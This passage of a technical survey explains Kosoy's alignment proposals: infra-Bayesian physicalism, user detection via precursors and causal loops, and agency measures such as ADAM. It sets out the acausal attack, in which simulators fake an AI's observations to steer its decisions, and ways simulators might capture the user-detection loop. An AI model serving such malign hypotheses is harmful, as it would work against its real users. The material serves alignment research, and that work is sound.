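However, the transform does not show that the program is idle under B. It also accepts the triple with α equal to {0}, because the swap again leaves no weight behind. A more detailed description of the world might reveal another record that does depend on the output. An agent can therefore be certain that a program is running but never that it is not. Kosoy and Appel accept this asymmetry because they want a more detailed description to narrow the agent's uncertainty without ever contradicting its earlier conclusions. The asymmetry leads to the monotonicity principle, the constraint that running more computations can never lower an outcome's value.

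#### Noisy records and mixed hypotheses

The test also works when the record is unreliable. Suppose the record matches the output 80 per cent of the time, whichever output occurs. The probabilities of the two records are then 80 and 20 per cent for one output, and 20 and 80 per cent for the other. Kosoy and Appel prove that the maximum probability that the program is idle is 1 minus the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between these distributions. Here the distance is 0.6, so the maximum is 0.4. The same probabilities arise if the record copies the output 60 per cent of the time and is set by a fair coin toss the other 40 per cent.

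Mixing hypotheses can hide a running program. Suppose the record equals the program's output under one hypothesis and is the opposite of the output under another, and the agent considers the two hypotheses equally likely. The program is running in either case. But if the agent averages the hypotheses before applying the transform, both records are equally likely for either output, so the record no longer depends on the output. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by transforming each hypothesis before combining the results. This order also lets hypotheses with different physical states share one prior, because the agent can drop Φ before it combines them.

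### Locating agents and stating their goals

An agent can find itself in a physicalist hypothesis if it knows its own source code. Its program takes the history of its actions and observations as input and returns its next action. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, the agent considers its program with a red room as input and asks whether the universe would differ if the program returned "raise the left hand" rather than "raise the right hand". If so, the universe runs the program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent can then compare the prediction with what it sees, without a separate bridge rule. It can more or less ignore hypotheses in which it doesn't exist.

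The same test can find programs other than the AI's own, so the AI can look for an agent in the universe whose observations it never shares. A Cartesian hypothesis did not allow this. To recognise such a program as an agent, the AI also needs a measure of agency, which the bridge transform does not provide.

To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its program follows that policy. It then picks the policy with the lowest expected loss in the worst case, where loss is the reverse of utility. But someone might run the agent's program with false memories, and an agent that took responsibility for those runs could never trust its memory, and so could not learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the policy only to histories in which the universe has also run every earlier step of the agent's program and the computer the agent uses for experiments has returned correct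 results.

"Infra-Bayesian Physicalism" tests its framework by translating Cartesian hypotheses into physicalist form. For an ordinary environment, the universe runs the agent's program on exactly the histories that occur, and each policy has the same expected loss as under the Cartesian hypothesis. This can fail if a predictor in the environment also simulates the agent in situations that never happen. An agent that cares only about its own experiences would then count the simulated ones too.

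#### Values that refer to computations

In Kosoy and Appel's framework, a physicalist agent's loss depends on which computations the universe runs and on their outputs. The loss is not defined directly on physical states because each hypothesis has its own set of states. An agent that valued diamonds as physical objects would need a rule for finding them among quantum fields or particles, and such a rule would bring back the problems of bridge rules. To value diamonds in this framework, an agent needs some theory of physics in which it can define a diamond. It then prefers the universe to run computations that trace the history of a world containing diamonds, whatever the universe is made of.

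This addresses the value ontology problem, since an agent can care about things it never observes. The loss function also has the same form for an AI and its user, even if their senses and available actions differ. Kosoy and Appel consider this an advantage for alignment because it could make the user's goals easier to transfer.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism requires accepting a controversial view of what exists. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the framework as a formal version of computationalist metaphysics, in which something exists if the universe instantiates a particular computation anywhere and in any way. A simulated tree is as real as a physical one. Filan compared a quantum universe that simulates a classical one with a classical universe that simulates a quantum one, and Kosoy agreed that a physicalist agent could not prefer one to the other. The framework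 cannot represent a user's preference for physical forests over simulated ones.

#### What the 2021 article leaves unproved

The 2021 article handles only finite sets of states and programs over a finite time, and it proves no regret bounds. Kosoy told Filan that its ideas should lead to at least some simple bounds. For example, if an agent can find out which universe it is in by running an experiment with almost no loss, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start, provided the experiment is not itself a trap.

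The article also describes the physical world by a set of states, but the real universe is quantum. In the same interview, Kosoy described a possible extension that gives every measurable quantity its usual quantum probabilities but leaves the correlations between different quantities completely unspecified. She believed this extension would reproduce the standard predictions, but was fully confident only in simple special cases.

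### Running a program or knowing its output

Tamsin Leake's exposition of Kosoy's alignment protocol illustrates the test with AKS, an algorithm that determines whether a number is prime. AKS would return TRUE for 2^82,589,933 − 1, a prime with almost 25 million digits. An AI can check whether, under its hypothesis, the universe would look different if AKS returned FALSE for this number. If it would, Leake concludes, someone or something in the world is running AKS on that number.

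But suppose nobody has run AKS on this number, and a computer has run a different primality test and displayed the result. An AI that knows both primality tests are correct cannot imagine a different output for one without imagining a different output for the other. If AKS had returned FALSE, the display would have been different, so AKS passes the counterfactual test even though no machine has run it.

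Martín Soto raised this kind of problem in 2022, in a critique of Kosoy's protocol. He imagined one program that tries to prove a formal system consistent by finding a model of it (a mathematical structure that satisfies its axioms), and another that tries to prove the system inconsistent by deriving a contradiction. They cannot both succeed, so an AI that knows basic mathematics will treat their outputs as connected. If the universe runs only one of them, changing the output of the other would still change the physical world. Soto added that the same can happen with programs that provably halt.

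Soto concluded that the test finds which outputs the universe contains information about, not which programs it runs. Kosoy had made the same observation in an earlier conversation. Soto thought this needed fixing, because people care about which programs are running. But he doubted that a small correction would work, since the behaviour follows so naturally from the framework.

In the comments, Kosoy defended treating functionally equivalent programs as the same. On her view, if one program is an uploaded human (a person's mind running as software), any program she knows to be functionally equivalent to it is also an uploaded human. Soto replied with a more troubling example. One program searches for a model of a theory. Another simulates a room in which a computer searches for a contradiction in the theory and gives a human an electric shock if it finds one, and the program outputs whether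 the human screamed. If one of the two searches is certain to finish within a time limit, each program's output determines the other's. Treating them as the same might then seem to imply that merely searching for a model creates a suffering person.

Kosoy answered that a simulated human involves many computations besides the final bit, including everything the human does in the meantime. If the universe runs only the search, those other outputs leave no trace in it, so the bridge transform does not imply that a human exists. Soto accepted this answer.

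Her answer works well for anything as complex as a person, so it serves the protocol's purpose of finding a user. But it does not show that the test detects running programs in the ordinary sense. A program with one bit of output, such as the primality test, counts as running if that bit is recorded somewhere and the AI can interpret it. By the same reasoning, a complete and accurate prediction of what someone would do in every situation would count as running that person, however the predictor arrived at it.

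The result also depends on what the agent already believes. If Θ excludes every computational universe in which some mathematical claim is false, the bridge transform treats the claim as settled by the physical facts, even when nothing outside the agent reflects it. Kosoy and Appel asked whether there is then an objective fact about which programs are running. They suggested that there might be, because an agent that has learned the claim is part of the universe and its state carries the information, so another agent that understood this should agree. They had no theorem for this, but they thought such agreement was important for alignment, since an AI and its user should pursue the same goals.

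### Copies of a computation

The bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program on a given input, but not how many times. Kosoy defended this to Filan by asking what would count as a second copy. Two servers in different rooms that run the same AI look like two copies, and moving them into one room should not change that. But a single machine might compute every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, or have thicker wires. She sees no clear point at which one copy becomes two, so in her view the number of copies is not well defined.

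A physicalist agent therefore does not consider itself ten times as likely to be in a universe with ten identical copies of it as in a universe with one. It does distinguish copies with different experiences. If the universe runs its program with both a red room and a green room as input, those are separate computations.

Soto granted that Kosoy had valid philosophical arguments, but objected that users may not share her view. For example, someone might believe that two identical simulated people living good lives are twice as valuable as one. The framework cannot represent this preference, because adding an identical run changes neither the outputs of programs nor the physical facts about them. Ordinary populations are less of a problem because people with different lives are different computations. Even if future generations agreed with Kosoy about copies, present users would still have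 many of the older intuitions. Soto thought this could cause errors when an AI tries to infer what its user wants.

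## Locating the user, 2022–2023: from precursors to a causal loop

Before an AI can infer what its user wants, it has to work out which agent the user is. It uses the bridge transform to determine which programs the universe runs under a given hypothesis. It then identifies which of those programs are agents using an agency measure, which scores how well a program is explained as the pursuit of a simple utility function. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls this combination an agent detector. It would find every agent in the universe, which may include animals, aliens, other AIs, people who died long ago and agents that the AI will build.

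Wiring the AI to its user would not be enough to identify the user. If sensors on a person's muscles send signals to the AI, the AI might learn to refer to the sensors instead of the muscles. The boundary between the person and the world is also unclear. A person's inputs could be the light on the retina or the electrical potentials at the surface of the brain, and inner speech might count as an output. Kosoy therefore tries to identify the user by how the user's program and the AI's program affect each other. Her first attempt was the 2022 protocol PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance).

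### Agentic causality and precursors

Agentic causality is the relation in which an agent H affects an agent G, meaning that G would have received different inputs had H followed another policy. For example, a person who types a question affects the AI that reads it, because another question would have given the AI a different input.

A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. More exactly, H is a precursor of G under the hypothesis Θ if, for some policy σ, imposing the condition "H follows σ" on Θ results in a universe that doesn't run G's source code. The programmer who wrote the AI is a precursor, as are the programmer's grandparents and an electrician who could have cut the power to the building.

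Agents that the AI creates do not qualify as precursors. The AI does not fix its own policy when it looks for precursors, so an agent whose existence depends on that policy does not count as running. Kosoy considered this exclusion necessary. Without it, the AI could build a new agent and make it the nominal user.

The definition has a technical flaw. An infra-Bayesian counterfactual keeps only the possibilities in which its condition holds, so it works for matters that the hypothesis leaves open. If Θ specifies that H creates G, there is no possibility in which H does anything else, and the test fails even though H is the most obvious precursor. Kosoy thought such hypotheses might be too complex to carry much weight. But a hypothesis that leaves H's choice completely open has a different problem. The AI judges its policies by the worst case, which here may be that it never exists, so the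 hypothesis may stop affecting its decisions. The test does work if H's choice depends on what G would do, as it might if H predicted the AI's behaviour before deciding whether to build it.

Her proposed repair, the soft counterfactual, also covers less specific versions of Θ that take only slightly longer to describe. Some of these may leave H's choice open even though Θ does not.

Kosoy later sketched a more elegant definition of causality, which applies the bridge transform twice. Let Q be the set of programs whose causes the AI wants to find, let Δ be the set of possible assignments of outputs to those programs, and let □(X) stand for the imprecise beliefs about X. The construction runs

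$$\Theta\in\Box(\Gamma\times\Phi)\;\to\; B\in\Box(\Gamma\times 2^{\Gamma}\times\Phi)\;\to\; B_\Delta\in\Box(\Gamma\times 2^{\Delta})\;\to\; C\in\Box(\Gamma\times 2^{\Gamma}\times 2^{\Delta})$$

The first arrow is the ordinary bridge transform. The second drops everything except the facts about the programs in Q. The third applies the transform again, with those facts in place of the physical state. The first transform finds the programs whose outputs affect the physical world, and the second finds those whose outputs affect whether the programs in Q run. For instance, if the universe runs G only when H outputs 1, H appears as a cause of G. There are two natural ways to carry out the middle step, and Kosoy was not sure which was correct.

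### The acausal attack

Which agents are precursors depends on the hypothesis, and some hypotheses contain agents that nobody would want the AI to serve. Paul Christiano described how such agents could take advantage of the Solomonoff prior, which gives some weight even to programs that describe universes quite unlike the real one. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of those universes and realise that agents elsewhere use such a prior to make important decisions. They could try to influence one of these agents by simulating its surroundings and writing down its observations, in order, in some easily specified place. The program "run this universe and read what is written there" is then a hypothesis about what the agent will observe.

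As long as the simulation is accurate, no observation counts against this hypothesis, so its weight relative to the true hypothesis depends on their lengths. For a Cartesian agent, the true hypothesis has to contain the laws of physics and the bridge rules that pick out the agent's sensors. The rival has to contain the laws of the simulators' universe and the place where they write. The simulators have already chosen an agent that makes important decisions, so the rival needs no extra bits to single one out. If the rival is 20 bits shorter, it starts with about a million times the weight of the true hypothesis. The simulators can then predict accurately until an important decision arises, and then predict whatever will make the agent do what they want.

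The attack is called acausal because no signal passes between the simulators and the agent, which is influenced only by its own reasoning about them. The simulators do not have to exist. A reader of Martín Soto's 2022 summary of PreDCA objected that no safety proposal could protect people who lived in an adversary's simulation. Soto replied that the danger doesn't depend on whether they do, since an AI in an ordinary universe might still come to believe a simulation hypothesis because its prior favours simple descriptions.

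According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, thinking about this attack led Kosoy to formulate the problem of Cartesian privilege. Physicalist hypotheses don't use bridge rules, so simulators no longer gain an advantage by avoiding them. But the AI's prior still includes simulation hypotheses. Under these hypotheses, the simulators could have prevented the AI from existing by not running the simulation, so they are precursors, and an AI that served all its precursors would serve them.

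### Classifying the precursors

PreDCA deals with simulators by sorting precursors into kinds. For each hypothesis in its prior, the AI does the following.

1. It finds all its precursors.
2. It checks whether any of them is definitely neither a human, nor an animal, nor an earlier AI. If so, it discards the hypothesis, which is probably a malign one, meaning a hypothesis that contains an agent able to steer the AI's decisions for its own ends.
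3. If the hypothesis survives, the AI decides which of the precursors are humans and combines their utility functions.

The second step needs a classifier that labels humans benign, simulators malign, and animals and earlier AIs irrelevant. It would not have to recognise every simulator. One malign precursor is enough to rule out a hypothesis, and Kosoy asked only that the classifier catch most of the malign hypotheses, measured by their weight in the prior. In her 2022 outline and a talk on the protocol, she proposed several kinds of evidence it could use:

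- how competently the precursor pursues its goals, which should be within the human range, whereas beings able to simulate a world would probably be far above it;
- how much computing power the precursor has;
- how well the precursor fits a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience;
- what is known about other AIs;
- how close the precursor was to the AI, in causal terms, when the AI started. A person at the keyboard is closer than a person in the next room.

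Kosoy named the classifier as one of her main concerns about the protocol. She had no concrete plan for building it, because it needed knowledge from outside computer science. She also worried that the definition of a precursor might have major conceptual holes.

Soto doubted that a model of human cognition would help much. The AI has to search an enormous space of hypotheses that contains all kinds of simulators, including close imitations of humans. The model would have to be very precise, because a rough one would also match the imitations. And it could describe only the computational properties of human thought. To use physical properties as well, the AI would have to recognise brains in whatever terms its hypotheses use to describe physics. That is an unsolved problem, and doing it would create another proxy that might fail under pressure.

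Soto feared that PreDCA had shifted the hardest part of alignment without making it easier. Designers who cannot reliably pick a safe AI out of all possible programs would instead have to remove the dangerous hypotheses from a space that might be just as large. Kosoy replied that she no longer thought the model of human cognition or the pruning mechanisms were necessary, because the user's position relative to the AI would serve most of the same purposes.

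### The causal loop

Kosoy added causal position to classification in PreDCA so that the AI would help its user in particular, rather than every human who ever lived and perhaps some earlier hominids. To measure how strongly one agent affects another, she imagined replacing the first agent's actions at some point with random ones. The strength of the effect is the mutual information, in bits, between those random actions and the second agent's observations, which is how much the observations reveal about the actions. If the AI displays a character chosen at random from 256, a person reading the screen receives all 8 bits. Someone outside the room who hears only whether the machine beeped receives at most 1 bit.

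The AI can use this measure to find the agents that its earliest actions could have influenced, and the agents that could have influenced what it observes up to some later time t. An agent in both groups could have been influenced by the AI and influenced it in return. For small values of t, only nearby agents are in both groups. As a first approximation, the user is the precursor that is in both groups at the smallest t.

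This measure is less reliable from the user to the AI than from the AI to the user, because the AI's sensors cannot record every nerve signal that leaves the user's brain, while the user can see every symbol the AI displays. Kosoy therefore suggested fixing t at a value at which only the user should qualify, and then choosing the agent with the strongest connection. At this stage she did not think the test could replace the search for malign agents, because a cleverly arranged simulation might cause the test to identify a malign agent as the user.

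The 2023 version, Physicalist Superimitation, uses a causal loop between the AI and the user to identify the user. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of an AI that starts running in a room with its user. The user can see everything the AI outputs, such as the characters on a terminal, and the AI can see much of what the user does through a camera. This creates a short, tight causal loop early in the AI's existence, which the AI shares with no other agent. The AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one agent in such a loop.

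#### Simulators inside the loop

Soto tested this rule on simulation hypotheses. He suggested that a simulator could make tiny changes to the simulated world from moment to moment, and could read the AI's outputs before the simulated user did, perhaps by slowing the simulation down. The tightest loop would then connect the AI to the simulator.

Kosoy answered that user detection would count every agent whose loop was tight enough to pass a fixed threshold, rather than choosing only the agent with the tightest loop. If a simulator passed the threshold, both it and the human would be users, and the AI would discard the hypothesis because it had two users. If the simulator fell short, the human would be the only user, and the AI would at least be serving the right person.

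The attack therefore succeeds only if the simulator passes and the human does not. Kosoy argued that a simulator cannot easily make the human fail, because the simulation has to match what the AI observes. It has to compute the AI and the user responding to each other, so the loop between them stays as tight as it would be in reality. Soto objected that this held only for details the AI was already certain about, and that a simulator could introduce a slight delay somewhere in the user's brain, where the AI could not check. Kosoy replied that a user whose responses took slightly longer would still pass the threshold, and Soto accepted this.

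She was more concerned about a simulation that contained only a rough model of the user. The model might be good enough to fool the AI but too crude to be detected as an agent. The simulator could then be the only agent in the loop, and the AI would serve it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* questions whether the AI could find a rough model indistinguishable from a real person, and suggests that the agent detector could accept low-fidelity simulations of people if necessary. Kosoy had also suggested to Soto that anything able to pass for the user might have to be an agent with similar goals, in which case the problem would solve itself. She expected that settling this would take more mathematics.

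#### Other agents in the room

In a footnote, Kosoy warns that the loop test also requires the designers to set the threshold for agency correctly and make sure that the real room contains no other agents, or they risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'". In that film, a scientist tests a teleportation machine on himself without noticing a housefly inside, and the machine merges the two.

If the agency threshold is too low, an insect or a piece of software might count as an agent, and if it is too high, the user might not. These errors are serious because the rule for discarding hypotheses, which removes simulators, could also remove the true hypothesis. Suppose a colleague sits beside the user and is in an equally tight loop with the AI. The true hypothesis then has two users, so the AI discards it, and any hypotheses it has left are false.

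Most AI systems have more than one developer and more than one user, so keeping everyone else out of the room is a demanding condition. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes a single user for simplicity and leaves the extension to groups as an exercise for the reader. It speculates in a footnote that no extension may be needed, because the AI might arrange cooperation among all the agents who could have affected its creation.

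### Why only the user's past counts

Once the AI has found its user, it could still change what the user wants. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking it. An AI that served whatever its user wanted at each moment would have a reason to hand out this drug.

Kosoy's protocol removes this reason by fixing the point when the AI begins to influence the user and using only what came before. If the AI drugs the user, the drugged person's wishes do not affect the AI's goal, and the earlier person presumably did not want to be drugged. PreDCA had the same feature, since only people as they were before any modification could count as precursors. Kosoy observed in 2022 that even taking the humans apart would not change which programs had been running before someone turned the AI on.

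A person's past behaviour covers only a small share of the situations the AI will face. But the framework treats the user as a program, which determines what the person would do in situations they never encountered, so the AI is not limited to copying past actions. The AI still has to choose among the infinitely many programs that would have produced the same observed behaviour. PreDCA would choose the one that scores highest on the agency measure. The 2023 version suggests that description complexity would probably resolve the remaining ambiguity.

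The AI also has to reconstruct the past from what it can observe in the present. Another reader of Soto's summary asked what would happen if someone destroyed or planted evidence. Soto replied that a capable AI would reconstruct the past as a whole instead of relying on a few photographs or possessions, and that tampering usually leaves physical traces. The reader asked whether anyone could show that enough traces would remain, since blowing up many things at once might destroy information the AI could not recover from elsewhere. Soto had no proof that they would, but he expected an AI with a badly mistaken picture of the world to be too incompetent to pose much danger. He acknowledged that the question might deserve more thought for extremely capable systems.

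The AI would have no motive to destroy this evidence, because under each hypothesis its goal depends on who the user was, and destroying the records doesn't change that. The more plausible danger is that someone else tampers with the evidence before or after the AI starts.

Because the AI uses only the past, it also ignores later changes in the user's values, even those that come from honest reflection. Soto worried that this would lock in the biases of one person or period. He granted that the AI would respect a user's wish to leave important decisions to future generations, but he expected the user's other attitudes to permanently affect the future. Kosoy did not consider lock-in a meaningful concern. As Soto understood her, she wanted an AI to serve her present preferences, which could include the long-term flourishing of humanity. Her answer is consistent, but it makes the accuracy of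 the AI's first inference very important, because later changes in the user's values cannot correct it.

### From kinds of agent to causal position

PreDCA would have needed a classifier to identify what kinds of agents its precursors were. The 2023 specification replaces the classifier with the loop test and has no separate step for finding precursors. A user must be in a tight causal loop with the AI from the beginning, but no longer has to be someone who could have prevented the AI from existing. An agent that the AI builds later would have no past free of the AI's influence, so it would be a poor candidate for a user even without the precursor test.

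This simplifies the problem, because a designer can control who is in a room much more easily than specify what makes a human different from an imitation. However, the argument that simulators cannot exploit the loop is still informal. Neither version includes a proof that exactly one agent passes the test under the true hypothesis, or that the agent who passes under a simulation hypothesis is the user. The 2023 version also relies on a conjecture that a physicalist AI and its user will reach similar beliefs from shared evidence.

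Soto doubted that any human-designed procedure could remove all the malign hypotheses, because attacks could take so many forms. Kosoy replied that cryptographers face an equally vast range of attacks and still have protocols that resist all of them under certain assumptions. She hoped to turn her informal arguments into a similar theorem, or at least a well-supported conjecture. That would require exact definitions of a tight loop, the threshold for counting as a user, and a roughly simulated agent. The 2023 specification provides none of these.

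## Inferring the user's utility function, 2022–2023

Once the AI has identified its user, it has a program that determines what the user would do in every situation, but it still has to work out what the user wants. Kosoy treats this as the mathematical problem of finding a rule that takes a program and returns the utility function the program pursues. She proposed one rule for PreDCA in 2022 and another in 2023. Both look for a simple utility function that the program pursues unusually well.

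### Why behaviour does not determine a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone cannot determine a person's preferences. They imagine an observer who knows a person's environment and complete policy π, so watching the person longer would add nothing. The observer tries to split the policy into a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

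Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π. Three compatible pairs are especially easy to build:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always returns π.
- The person wants to do exactly what π does. The reward is 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
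- The person wants to avoid doing what π does, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

An AI that makes no further assumptions cannot limit the harm it might do. Whatever policy it follows, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function compatible with everything it knows.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity, fails here. Suppose the shortest program for π has 1,000 bits. Applying a planner to a reward function is a simple operation, so any compatible pair must contain nearly 1,000 bits of information. Each of the three pairs above needs only π and a few bits of instructions, so all three are close to the minimum. A reasonable account of the person also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. This probably takes many more bits,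 though that claim is a conjecture supported by an informal argument.

Simplicity does not even distinguish a person's goals from their opposite. If a planner p produces the person's policy π from a reward function R, then a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p produces the same policy from −R. The two explanations are almost equally complex, but an AI that adopted the reversed one would work against the person's goals.

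Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share some of these, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally.

### The 2022 agency measure

In PreDCA, the following formula measures how well a program G pursues a utility function U:

$$g(G|U)=-\log\Pr_{\pi\in\xi}\left[U(\lceil G\rceil,\pi)\ge U(\lceil G\rceil,G^*)\right]$$

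The symbols have the following meanings:

- G* is the policy that the program actually follows.
- ⌈G⌉ is the boundary between the program and the rest of the world, which its inputs and outputs cross.
- U(⌈G⌉, π) is the utility that would result if a program following the policy π occupied that boundary.
- ξ is a probability distribution over policies, and π is a random policy drawn from it.

The probability is the chance that a random policy does at least as well as the program according to U. With base-2 logarithms, g is 10 bits if one random policy in 1,024 does as well, and 20 bits if about one in a million does.

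A high g is not enough, because a table is extremely good at being exactly the table it is. PreDCA therefore penalises complicated utility functions. The probability that G has the utility function U is

$$\Pr[U]\propto\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi\in\xi}\left[U(\lceil G\rceil,\pi)\ge U(\lceil G\rceil,G^*)\right]}$$

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function. The agency of G with respect to U is g(G|U) − K(U). Dividing by the probability in the denominator is the same as multiplying by 2 to the power of g, so Pr[U] is proportional to 2 to the power of this agency score. The most probable utility function is therefore also the one that makes the program look most like an agent.

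#### An agent with twenty choices

Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two options and gets 18 right. The utility function counts correct choices and takes 8 bits to describe. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to make the choices. Of these, 1 gets all 20 right, 20 get 19 right and 190 get 18 right, so 211 do at least as well as the agent. If ξ gives every policy the same probability, g is log₂(1,048,576/211), or about 12.3 bits. Subtracting the 8 bits for the utility function gives an agency score of about 4.3.

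The other explanations of the same behaviour give these results:

| Utility function | Policies that do at least as well | g (bits) | Complexity (bits) | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Make the correct choices | 211 | 12.3 | 8 | 4.3 |
| Make the wrong choices | 1,048,555 | about 0 | 8 or slightly more | about −8 |
| Indifferent to everything | 1,048,576 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Act exactly like this agent | 1 | 20 | 15.6 plus overhead | at most 4.4 |

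The measure easily rejects the reversed goal and the agent that wants nothing because it favours goals that the agent pursues well, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann considered only the total complexity of each explanation. Kosoy presents her position as the opposite of theirs, but her measure avoids their result by adding this preference, which is a normative assumption of the kind they asked for.

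The last row of the table is harder to reject. Writing out all 20 choices would take 20 bits and give a score of 0. A shorter description uses 8 bits for the original goal and log₂ 190, about 7.6 bits, to identify the two choices that depart from it. The total is 15.6 bits, plus the overhead of combining these instructions. If that overhead is even one bit, the contrived utility loses, but only by a small margin.

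Equal weighting generally produces this near tie. Given any goal, one can list the policies that do at least as well as the agent and then specify the agent's policy by its position in the list. For a list of 211 policies, this takes about 7.7 bits, the same amount by which g rises from 12.3 to 20. The contrived utility therefore never trails the genuine goal by more than its overhead.

#### Which random policies?

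A reader of Leake's exposition asked what distribution ξ was supposed to be. The reader argued that if ξ gives every sequence of actions the same probability, and a person takes more actions than the number of bits needed to describe their brain, the formula would assign that person the goal of acting exactly like that brain.

A longer version of the example supports this objection. Suppose a person's program takes 1,000 bits to describe and makes a million binary choices, 90 per cent of them correct by the person's genuine utility function, which takes 100 bits to describe. The fraction of random sequences that do as well is about 2 to the power of −531,000, so the genuine utility function scores about 530,900. The contrived one matches only one sequence, so its g is 1,000,000, and it takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, which gives it a score of about 999,000. In the shorter example,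 each mistake made the contrived utility function's description longer. Here the 1,000-bit program already determines every mistake, so the description stays the same length while g grows with every choice.

Commenters replied that ξ should favour simple policies. If a policy's weight is about 2^(−K(π)), a random draw gives the person's exact policy with probability about 2^(−1,000). The contrived utility then has a g of about 1,000, but its own complexity cancels this, leaving a score of about 0. Suppose the shortest program that achieves the genuine goal as well as the person does has 800 bits, and few other programs match it. Subtracting the genuine goal's complexity then leaves a score of about 700. The objection is therefore correct for equal weights, and the 2022 formula works only with a suitable choice of ξ.

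### The Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy replaces the 2022 formula with the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), which compares the lengths of programs directly. She presents it as an improvement on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's intelligence measure, which scores a policy by its expected reward under the Solomonoff prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure by definition.

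Legg and Hutter's measure assumes that the agent's goal is to maximise a reward signal, so it cannot be used to infer what an unfamiliar agent wants. It also depends on the universal computer used to measure program length. This choice matters little for Kolmogorov complexity, which changes by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that Legg–Hutter intelligence has no such guarantee and is entirely subjective. With an unlucky choice of computer, even AIXI can behave very badly. For instance, it might repeat one action forever because its prior gives so much weight to worlds where doing anything else leads to permanent disaster.

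ADAM treats both the utility function and the universal computer as things to infer:

$$g(\pi)=\max_{U,M}\left[\min_{\pi':\;E_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,E_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U,M)\right]$$

Here π is the policy under examination, U is a computable utility function over histories of actions and observations, M is a universal computer, and ζ_M is the Solomonoff prior that M defines. E_{ζ_Mπ}[U] is the utility that π can expect under that prior. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes U and M together, measured on a fixed reference computer. The calculation has three steps:

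1. Choose a goal U and a prior ζ_M, and find the expected utility of π.
2. Find the shortest program for any policy π′ that does at least as well by that goal and prior. Its length measures how hard the agent's performance is to match.
3. Subtract the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the prior. The agency of π is the highest result over all goals and priors.

The formula includes the prior because strange beliefs can explain behaviour just as easily as strange goals. Someone who carries an umbrella every day might hate getting wet or might believe that it always rains. Without a penalty on strange beliefs, any policy could be explained by a belief that every other policy leads to disaster.

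#### What the score means

For a computable policy, the agency score cannot exceed K(π). The policy does at least as well as itself, so the minimum in the second step is at most K(π), and the subtraction in the third can only lower it. Kosoy therefore interprets g(π) as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. If a 1,000-bit policy scores 700, most of its complexity serves a goal, but if it scores near 0, its complexity may serve no purpose.

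The same comparison handles the contrived utility, which rewards doing exactly what π does. A few extra instructions are enough to recover π from a description of this utility function, so its complexity is at least about K(π). The minimum in the second step is at most K(π), so the difference is at most about zero. An agent gets a high score only if some goal is much easier to describe than the behaviour needed to achieve it.

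In an exchange with Kosoy about an earlier version of the measure, a commenter pointed out that a short wrapper can turn any policy into a utility maximiser, which seemed to make every policy goal-directed. Kosoy replied that a small overhead is not enough, since a real agent's goal has to be much shorter than its policy, and the wrapper does not produce such a goal.

AIXI has infinite agency for any universal computer that makes it uncomputable, because no program can match its performance. Computable policies can have arbitrarily high agency, and changing the reference computer changes a policy's agency by at most a constant. Kosoy knew little else about the measure in 2023. She expected, but had not proved, that most randomly generated policies have little agency, even though a policy that records a million coin tosses is extremely complex.

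The 2022 formula with a simplicity prior closely resembles ADAM. If many short programs do as well as the agent, their combined weight can lower the 2022 score below what the length of the shortest one would suggest. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists variants that use such priors and leaves open whether they agree with ADAM up to a small error. Kosoy slightly prefers the version above because she can show that its scores have no upper limit for computable policies.

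Nobody can calculate ADAM in practice, because neither Kolmogorov complexity nor the Solomonoff prior is computable. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more practical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, for causal models and Markov decision processes, and provides algorithms for computing it. The measure adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, and works with a known utility function, a class of candidates or a set of variables the agent might care about. The paper proves that the measure has several desirable properties and demonstrates the algorithms in small experiments. The experiments show that a measure of goal-directedness can be computed in simple models, but they do not test ADAM's search over every computable goal.

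ADAM also has AIXI's value ontology problem, because its utility functions depend only on the agent's own actions and observations. Kosoy expects to modify ADAM as researchers solve this and AIXI's other problems.

### Powerful optimisers with short programs

A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argued that ADAM can give a low score to a very powerful agent. Such an agent's program could contain a utility function U, a general method for approximating the best policy, and a number n that sets how much computation to use. The program's length is about K(U) + K(n) + C, where C is the length of the method. Subtracting K(U) leaves only K(n) + C.

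The number n can be enormous and still have a short description. The Ackermann function, for example, grows so fast that A(4, 4) is already far too large to write out. Describing n = A(k, k) takes only about log₂ k bits plus a constant, so with k = 1,000, about 10 bits beyond that constant are enough to make the program use a vast amount of computation. The commenter estimated that the program's agency would be at most about 2C + log₂ k. This estimate relies on a plausible but unproven assumption to account for the possibility that some other goal gives the program a higher score.

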